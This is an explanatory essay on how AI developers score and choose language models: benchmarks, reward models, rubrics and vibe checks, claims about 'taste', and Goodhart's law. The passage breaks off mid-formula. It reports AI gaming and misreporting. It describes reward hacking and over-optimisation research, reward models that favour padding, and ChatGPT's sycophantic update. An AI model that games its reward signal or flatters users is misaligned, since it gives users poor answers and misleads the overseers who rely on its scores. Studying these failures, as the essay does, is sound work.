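# Can measured scores capture what makes an AI model good? Metrics, taste and beauty in AI development

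## How AI companies decide that one model is better than another

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other material by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many versions of a model and release only a few, which they choose largely by metrics. A metric is any number people use to judge a model, such as a test score or the share of users who click a thumbs-up. The most familiar metrics come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Anyone can run two models on the same benchmark and compare the results.

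Much of what people want from a model is hard to score. An essay can be accurate but dull, and a web page can work but look ugly. People disagree about whether raising a model's scores improves these qualities too or harms them because they are hard to measure. Some think every quality can be measured, even taste, which is the ability to tell better from worse when no rule decides. Others think that optimising the qualities that have scores damages those that don't. A third group thinks that no score, however refined, can replace aesthetic judgement.

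### Where numbers enter during training

Large companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model processes a huge amount of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Olmo 3. OpenAI's models learn from public internet data, data from partner organisations, and material from users, trainers and researchers, according to the company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the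 model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so predicting a bad essay well lowers it just as predicting a good one does.

People still have to decide which text goes into the mixture, and they use benchmarks to do it. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days that Olmo 3 needed, on as many as 1,024 processors, and the whole run would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. That is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so the team compared options on small trial models. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, and noise can hide the differences between them. Ettinger and colleagues therefore averaged scores over clusters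 of related tasks and, for the small models, developed proxies (metrics that stand in for qualities that are harder to measure). They tested models on more examples of noisy tasks or dropped those tasks. Dropping a noisy task makes statistical sense, but a quality that only noisy tasks can detect then has no influence on these early decisions.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training on pairs of prompts and responses, and that the measure is again the next-token loss. The model learns to imitate these examples, so its behavior depends heavily on who chose them.

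The next step is pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. The older way to use these choices is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each output a number, and in the standard set-up the gap between two numbers corresponds to how often people prefer one output to the other. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% would pick the higher-scoring output. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the chosen and rejected outputs and needs no separate reward model.

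Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. The rating is the reward signal, the number this stage trains the model to raise. OpenAI outlines this procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please.

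For mathematics and code, a simple program can often provide the reward by checking the answer or running the software. Where no such check exists, developers can use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an output. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), researchers trained one model to write rubrics, using thousands of examples from human experts, and another to apply them, using human gradings. Turning a rubric into a training target can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial that used rubric scores as a reward, on 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The grading cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps, and the average score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model.

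OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written guidelines and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model. OpenAI calls the choice of signals a difficult question and says that "each one has its quirks".

### What OpenAI checks before a release

The same document describes how the company decided, as of May 2025, whether an updated model was fit to release. Staff tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones into a single candidate model, and ran four kinds of checks on it.

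Offline evaluations are datasets of tasks that companies can run without live users. Some test mathematics, coding and chat, and others test personality and general usefulness. Staff can run them on every candidate model and compare the results with last month's. OpenAI treats them as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", acknowledging that they don't measure usefulness directly. They also cover only what somebody thought to include. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research group Epoch AI found that scores change with the wording of the prompt, the settings and the testing tool, and most of all with the company hosting the model. A lead of a point or two between figures from different sources may therefore mean nothing.

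In expert hands-on testing, experienced staff use the model at length and report how it seems to them. OpenAI calls this "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work also involves "an element of judgment and taste". Hands-on testing is meant to catch what automated tests and user statistics miss. However, a few people can try only so many things, and they tend to notice what they are already worried about. A tester's sense that something is off is also hard to weigh against good scores, and in April 2025 OpenAI released the sycophantic update despite such misgivings.

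Users run vibe checks too. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*. They found that 82% had tested models this way and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI every day, so the figures describe enthusiasts. Even these enthusiasts most often named correctness as a criterion for judging an answer (92%), compared with 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their own way of working.

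Safety evaluations can stop a release. In 2025 they mostly covered harm that malicious users might cause and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI tracked invented facts and deception, but mostly did not hold back a model over them. Coverage has since widened, and OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on invented facts, deception, and how the models perform in cases that users had flagged. Such tests show that a model meets a minimum standard, but a model can meet it and still write badly.

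The last check is an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a model to different users and compares how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test's great strength is that only this check involves real people with their own problems. But the company cannot tell from the totals why people preferred a version, and users click before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI has noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

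### Who picks the metrics

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered published scores on 133 benchmarks and found that roughly four in five came from the company that built the model. The scores are concentrated in mathematics, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step job.

Ease of checking surely explains part of that pattern. A program can mark a sum instantly and also serve as a reward signal, whereas judging a short story takes a reader's time, and two readers may disagree. Customer demand explains another part, because businesses pay for code and office work. Coding benchmarks may be common as much because of demand as convenience, and counting scores can't separate the two reasons. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested professional work, healthcare and the life sciences alongside software and mathematics.

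Companies also compare their models with rivals' models, because a score means little to a buyer without another company's score beside it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted across 139 releases in 2025. They argue that press releases and company blog posts, more than peer-reviewed papers, now define the state of the art. With so many benchmarks, a company has plenty of choice about which scores to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) kept only the benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent release reports, on the assumption that these are the ones developers rely on as evidence.

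A missing score is harder to interpret, because developers leave out benchmarks for different reasons. Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and newer reports often omit it because it no longer separates good models from better ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a developer may also omit a benchmark for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

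Commercial pressure has distorted some comparisons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). A study described in Columbia Journalism Review found that large companies had also tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, and released only the best scores. It is less clear whether such practices distort the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that eight big developers had reported with those on benchmarks they had not, and found a difference too small to count as statistical evidence of gaming. The test was crude, because a benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight had published a single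 score on it. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that reported scores are mostly the result of gaming.

### What a release announcement reports in 2026

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, contains 40 rows of scores in nine categories, with columns for rival models. OpenAI included some rows where Astra trails, such as a general intelligence index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 65.7 to 61.2. One row, "Internal Design Tasks", covers design in general. Astra scores 50.0% on it, its predecessor 47.4% and Claude Fable 5 35.8%, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. No row is devoted to prose quality. In the text around the tables, OpenAI nonetheless promises "stronger visual judgment", and a customer at the legal software company Harvey compares the model to "a discerning lawyer".

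Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers the company's November 2026 model, has a similar table but, unusually, gives two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office-type knowledge work. One comes from grading against a rubric. The other is an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess that summarises the results of head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
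| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 meets more of the written requirements, but Opus 5.5 ranks first in head-to-head comparisons. That disagreement is slight, because a 15-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 52% of the time. The disagreement is larger for Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Their rubric scores are almost identical, but Opus's 189-point Elo lead implies that it would win about three comparisons in four. The rubric mostly didn't measure what the judges preferred about Opus, which may have been better work or only a more attractive surface.

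Companies now compare models on cost as well as scores. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for nearly the same result. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the next setting down. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI likewise presented GPT-6.2 Astra in November as 5.2 points better than its predecessor on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost.

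Other claims have no number in the main table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly. Franzen cites early users whose gains are "harder to capture in a table", though Anthropic selected those testimonials.

### What people mean by "taste"

Companies now advertise taste as a feature. Anthropic, for example, called its Opus 4.7 model "more tasteful". A spokesperson told Axios, in *AI's taste test*, that this meant output closer to what an experienced practitioner in the field "would consider great work". Taste here means the aesthetic quality of the output, such as the layout of a slide or the rhythm of a paragraph. Anthropic's definition relies on experts' judgment, so it works only to the extent that experts agree.

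The investor Marc Andreessen says that AI lacks taste, by which he means that it can't yet tell which companies are the best to invest in. Taste in this sense is skill in choosing between options, and it need not involve beauty. Researchers use it when they pick a promising problem or drop a hopeless experiment. Results can show whether such a choice was right, though perhaps only years later.

Taste can also mean whatever a person happens to like, which varies a great deal from person to person. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge coding answers as different imagined users would. On identical standard prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons when the judge played a beginner and in 91% when it played an advanced programmer. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the result shows how an average preference could differ from what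 almost every individual user prefers.

How much people like a model's output can easily differ from its aesthetic quality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "really struck" by a story that one of the company's models had written, but people on X mocked it. "Taste" has several meanings that call for different tests, although the investor Hunter Walk told Axios that the word has lost all meaning. A/B tests record what users like, while expert hands-on testing comes closer to measuring aesthetic quality. Neither reveals much about whether a model would choose the right experiment to run next.

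## The case that quality can be measured, taste included

Some researchers and companies think people can measure every quality of a model, even the ones nobody can define. Their evidence starts in the 1960s, when AI research had no shared tests.

### Shared tests and unaided judgement

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit. He complained that a typical team built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything clear from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek* (2010) that the letter and an earlier report on machine translation, by a committee Pierce chaired, halted most American research in both fields.

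Fred Jelinek's team at IBM compared algorithms on fixed training and testing material, using a metric that a program calculated automatically. DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted the method for a speech recognition programme that began in 1986, in which research groups competed on the same task. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But small improvements accumulated for decades, and by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough for many uses without any major breakthrough. The scores also helped justify steady funding long before anyone had a successful product.

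Shared tests can also help overcome a field's prejudices. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, once carried a stigma among AI researchers, as Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without striking results on benchmarks such as ImageNet, which tests whether programs can label photographs. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, who criticise benchmark culture in *Position* (2026), agree that shared tasks made progress directly comparable between laboratories. They add that around 2000, a rival method looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day than neural networks, the programs that deep learning trains, and researchers shifted their attention to it. Benchmarks had therefore encouraged some of the neglect of neural networks that ImageNet results later ended.

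The alternative to a test is somebody's opinion, and opinions are easy to sway. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to hundreds of reviewers. About 65% recommended rejection when they saw only the name of its little-known author, compared with 23% when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author. Price can also sway people. *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann and colleagues, 2008) found that volunteers enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it cost $90 rather than $10. Experts who try a new AI model may also be swayed, because they usually know which company made it and may be tired or in a bad mood that day.

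These experiments are a strong argument for hiding the label but a weaker one for benchmarks, because a judge who doesn't know which model wrote what can compare two outputs without a scoring rule.

### Turning choices into scores

A reader who can't explain why one poem is better than another can still pick the better one. People who think taste is measurable build on this, because anyone can count choices. The standard way to turn the counts into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives output A a score a and output B a score b, and assumes that

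P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Dividing the chance that A wins by the chance that B wins gives the odds, and the formula makes these equal to exp(a − b). Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Suppose judges compare A and B 100 times and A wins 75. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so exp(a − b) = 3 and a − b is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. This gap is about 191 points on the Elo scale that companies use in release announcements. With only 100 comparisons, the usual 95% interval for A's true winning rate runs from about 66% to 83%.

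The scores become more useful with a third output, C. If B beats C in 60 comparisons out of 100, then b − c is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Adding this to the gap between A and B puts A about 1.50 above C, so A should beat C roughly 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Judges can then test this prediction, and it might fail because people's choices sometimes go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce a circle, so the data can show that the model is wrong about taste.

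### Fitting a reward model

A Bradley-Terry score belongs to a single output, so it cannot rate an essay that nobody has judged yet. A reward model calculates a score from the text itself, which lets it rate new essays. To fit one, a company collects many prompts, each with a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that the judge would prefer the chosen response. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, as in pretraining.

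If the chosen response scores 1.10 higher, the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If it scores 1.10 lower, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. The training program adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, and the comparisons that the model gets badly wrong have more effect on the adjustment.

This procedure captures both which response people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. For the pair that split the judges 75 to 25, the average loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two responses equally, and 0.65 if it gives the favourite a 90% chance of winning. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the favourite scores 1.10 higher. In practice most pairs get only one judgement or a few, so the reward model has to learn patterns across thousands of pairs. The company can test it on comparisons kept out of training, by counting how often the response that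 people chose gets the higher score.

Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026) describes how Surge, a company that helps AI developers refine their models, collects judgements of taste. Poets read pairs of AI-written poems side by side, then rate and comment on them. Nobody has to write down what makes a poem good. Other experts could do the same with page layouts or building materials. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, says that abilities people believed were uniquely human "just turn out to be patterns the models can learn". Chen sells this service, and Ben Huffman, who runs a rival business, doesn't believe anyone can give a model taste.

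### Experts as the measuring instrument

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty in measuring creativity. In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which counts a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. The judges must know the field. They work alone, without training or a shared definition of creativity, and see the works in different random orders. They rate the works against one another rather than against an absolute standard, which would be unfair to, say, children's collages. They also rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings merely repeat those scores.

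Last, the researcher calculates how closely the judges agree. Their average rating counts as a measurement only if they agree well. The level of agreement among good judges varies from field to field.

The definition of "tasteful" that Anthropic gave Axios relies on experienced practitioners in the same way, which makes it easy to test. Anthropic could show designers slides from Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, without saying which model made them, and count how often they prefer each model's. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, mentions better interfaces, slides and documents but gives no score for taste, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

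The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told the designer Celine Nguyen, for *Why We Like Things*, that language models already incorporate "judgments of taste", from literary criticism to the numerical ratings people give to responses. Weatherby thinks the belief that taste is the last thing left to humans comes from industry leaders' anxiety about their own jobs.

Nguyen partly supports this. She learned design by looking at thousands of images, sorting them into styles and taking criticism from colleagues, which she notes is much like how companies train models. But she doubts that more data produces great work. Anthropic's models have trained on at least 482,460 books, yet she still prefers the stories of Lydia Davis, who has surely read fewer. Both views may be right, since a model can contain a huge number of judgements and apply them badly. Critics also contradict one another, so somebody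 has to decide which judgements should count more.

### What people can check, models can learn

Models also improve fastest at tasks people can check. The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known version of this argument in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, while checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

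Wei lists five conditions that make it easy to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by generating candidates and testing them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point, calling verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI can learn to do well (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

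If this is right, a company that refuses to measure beauty doesn't protect it, because its model gets better at mathematics and code while the beauty of its work doesn't improve. Wei expects such a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that people can verify. But preparation can make a hard task easy to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a program.

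Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei himself says, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with. It is still plausible that AI improves more readily on tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward signal and can't improve what that signal doesn't measure, except through spillover, where work on a scored quality also improves an unscored one.

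A reward model meets some of the list's requirements, even for poetry. It is fast and can handle many outputs at once and rank them. But it doesn't make people agree about poems, and its scores may not closely match the poems' quality.

### Grading with rubrics

Rubrics are the main attempt to deal with that last problem. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question in medicine and science, usually with an expert-quality answer to work from. A second model judged whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria the response met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

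One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one, and one pitfall, which is failing to warn against correcting the acidity too fast. In training, the team weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall at 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that meets both essential criteria and two of the important ones, but omits the warning, earns 3.4 out of 5.3, or 0.64. If it also gave the warning and explained why the doctor should correct only part of the imbalance at first, it would earn 0.94.

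On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians, the best version of the method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating alone. Part of that gain may reflect one judge's taste, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test. But the method also gained 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where a judge's taste hardly matters.

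Two details complicate the idea that quality is a sum of parts. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise. The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the weights, so the rubric seems to have helped more by guiding judgement than by replacing it.

Medicine has right answers in a way that fiction doesn't. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) tried rubrics on open-ended writing. For each request, a model proposed 15 to 20 qualities that mattered, merged them into five to eight, and described what a text would look like at each level of each quality. The writing model received the rubric before it wrote, and training then rewarded it for a high score.

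On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests, the smaller of two models rose from 0.681 to 0.863, and in literature and art from 0.64 to 0.84. Four human experts, who didn't know which model had written which text, also gave it higher scores, up from 0.546 to 0.708. This is good evidence that people could see the improvement, but less good evidence of taste, because the experts used the same criteria as the automated judges and weren't asked which text they would rather read. The quality of the rubrics also mattered a great deal. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single step gave no benefit in the first stage of training, where the model being trained scored 0.719 with them and 0.725 without.

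Rubrics can also penalise faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that credits a response for avoiding undesirable properties. This may suit judgements of taste, since people often find a cliché easier to name than a virtue. In the small trial in *Autorubric*, style was easier to train than accuracy, at least where it could be judged with a yes-or-no question. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, and still failed some criteria for content and fact.

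### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason

A reward model can predict what people will choose without capturing why they choose it. If the better essay in every comparison also happened to be the longer one, a reward model that only counted words would predict every choice perfectly, but it would fail once the better essay was the shorter one. Actual reward models have a milder form of this problem. Gunjal and colleagues note that those trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, praises pairwise comparison for giving a single number but warns that nobody can be sure what it measures, because it mixes style and correctness in unknown proportions.

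The single number also does not show who disagreed. The gap is 1.10 if 100 readers each choose A three times out of four, and also if 75 readers always choose A and 25 always choose B. In the first case A is slightly better for everyone, but in the second the company will disappoint a quarter of its readers every time. The company's own choices also affect the result. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company that the outcome depends on the taste of the experts and of the managers who write their instructions and decide whose choices count for more.

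Supporters can fairly reply that people don't know their reasons either. An editor may pick the right manuscripts for decades and explain the choices poorly, yet people still credit the editor with taste. A company choosing between two finished versions of a model may need only a good prediction of which one readers will prefer.

Training is harder, because it changes the outputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when a test score supports a conclusion about new cases. In the standard case, the test examples must be independent of the model, drawn from the same population as the new cases, and numerous enough. A reward model that predicts people's choices well on last month's essays meets these conditions for other essays of that kind. Once the language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score, it writes essays of a new kind, and the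 old accuracy figure no longer applies to them. The reward model would probably still work if it had learned the real reasons for people's choices, but if it had learned to count words, it would reward padding.

Companies can reduce the risk by collecting new comparisons as the outputs change. That takes more expert time, and Huffman's company, Contra, says leading creative professionals can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for it.

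## The case that optimising some qualities harms the unscored ones

Economists described failures like that of the word-counting reward model long before language models existed. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

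*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. A tail had been decent evidence of a dead rat, but once the bounty began, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

### Why measures fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures.

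Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score equals quality plus random error, the top-scoring essays are partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an essay that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players on height alone.

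Extremal failure happens when optimisation produces cases unlike any that people used to check the measure. For example, length may be a good sign of quality among answers of 100 to 300 words, but not at 3,000.

In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial failure happens when somebody with different goals exploits the measure, as the rat catchers did.

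With regressional noise, a high score tends to overstate quality, but the essay with the higher score is still the better bet. Gao and colleagues point out that such simple noise can never make quality fall as the score rises, so harm requires another mechanism or a less simple kind of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. Harm is more likely when huge errors are fairly common.

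Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that symptoms alone don't show which mechanism is at work. A model that scores well but writes badly could be an example of any of the four.

### Rewards for measurable work

A company that scores only its model's correctness might put less work into the model's prose, even if it measures correctness perfectly. This problem is separate from Goodhart's law, which concerns the gap between a measure and the thing it measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer strongly rewards the tasks it can measure, workers move effort to those tasks from the ones it can't.

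A worker has limited effort to split between two tasks, and each further hour on a task achieves a bit less than the one before. The worker spends each hour on the task where it brings the greater reward. If the reward for the measured task rises, the worker moves hours to it from the other task until an extra hour on either would again bring the same reward.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. A language model doesn't get tired, so "effort" has to mean some other limited resource. Wang and Huang have computation in mind, but it could also be answer length, training examples or staff time. The argument works only if correctness and prose compete for the same resource.

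Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to divide between correctness, c, and prose, p. The value of the model is √c + √p, where the square roots represent diminishing returns. The metric is √c, because nobody scores prose.

| Effort on correctness | Effort on prose | Metric | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
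| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving all the effort to correctness raises the metric from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers the value from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of the drop in value comes at the end. The first unit moved raises the metric by 10% and lowers the value by about 0.5%, while the last raises the metric by 5% and lowers the value by 21%.

Few companies would optimise for the metric alone, as in the last row, so Wang and Huang assume that a model's behaviour depends partly on the metric and partly on what the company really wants. If the two count equally, the effort in this example splits 8 to 2. If the metric counts for nine-tenths, the split is about 9.9 to 0.1. They prove that, whatever the proportions, the unscored qualities never get more effort than in the best allocation, and that total value is lower.

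### How much spillover would be enough?

Work on correctness probably improves prose too, because a writer who has understood an argument usually explains it more clearly. The table leaves this effect out. Suppose each unit of effort on correctness also does as much for prose as k units of direct work. If a company puts all its effort into correctness, then c = 10, p = kc, and the value is √10 × (1 + √k). This is more than the even split's 4.47 whenever k exceeds about 0.17, so the company would be better off than with the even split even if correctness work were only a fifth as good for prose as direct work.

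That threshold is a little too low, because it compares the new model with an old one that had no spillover. If the five units already devoted to correctness had been improving the prose too, k would have to exceed about 0.25. Until k reaches about 0.38, some mixture of the two kinds of work still beats putting everything into correctness.

Wang and Huang accept that an unscored quality can "free-ride" on work on a scored one, but they expect some neglect to remain unless the two are perfectly correlated. In this example, no neglect remains once the spillover exceeds 0.38, because the split that is best for the metric is then also best overall. The dispute therefore depends on the size of the spillover, which only experiments can measure. It may well differ between qualities, with clarity gaining more from correctness than rhythm does.

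### Leaving a quality out of the target

In the table, the value never falls below 3.16. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that the loss can be much worse. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's target includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources. The machine keeps improving its score on the target until it can improve it no further.

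The first result is that if the machine settles into a stable state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. But the main theorem shows that optimising the incomplete target will eventually push overall value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

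Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the target includes only revenue and engagement, the machine maximises it by raising each to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls, ending below its starting point whichever two attributes the target includes.

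Two of the theorem's assumptions may not hold for prose. The first is that an attribute can become extremely bad. It isn't obvious that prose can, since a dull but correct answer is still useful, although an unreadable one may be worthless. The second is that the machine can always trade an unmentioned attribute for a mentioned one. Spillover breaks this assumption, because if careful reasoning makes the text clearer, the machine can't improve the reasoning by sacrificing clarity.

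Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and show that leaving some terms out of the true reward usually fails to produce such a proxy. If the machine may choose between actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where either it or the true reward never changes. The proof establishes that a harmful way of raising the proxy exists, but not that training will find it.

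### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both those models and the large one.

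They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed from where they started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

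R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

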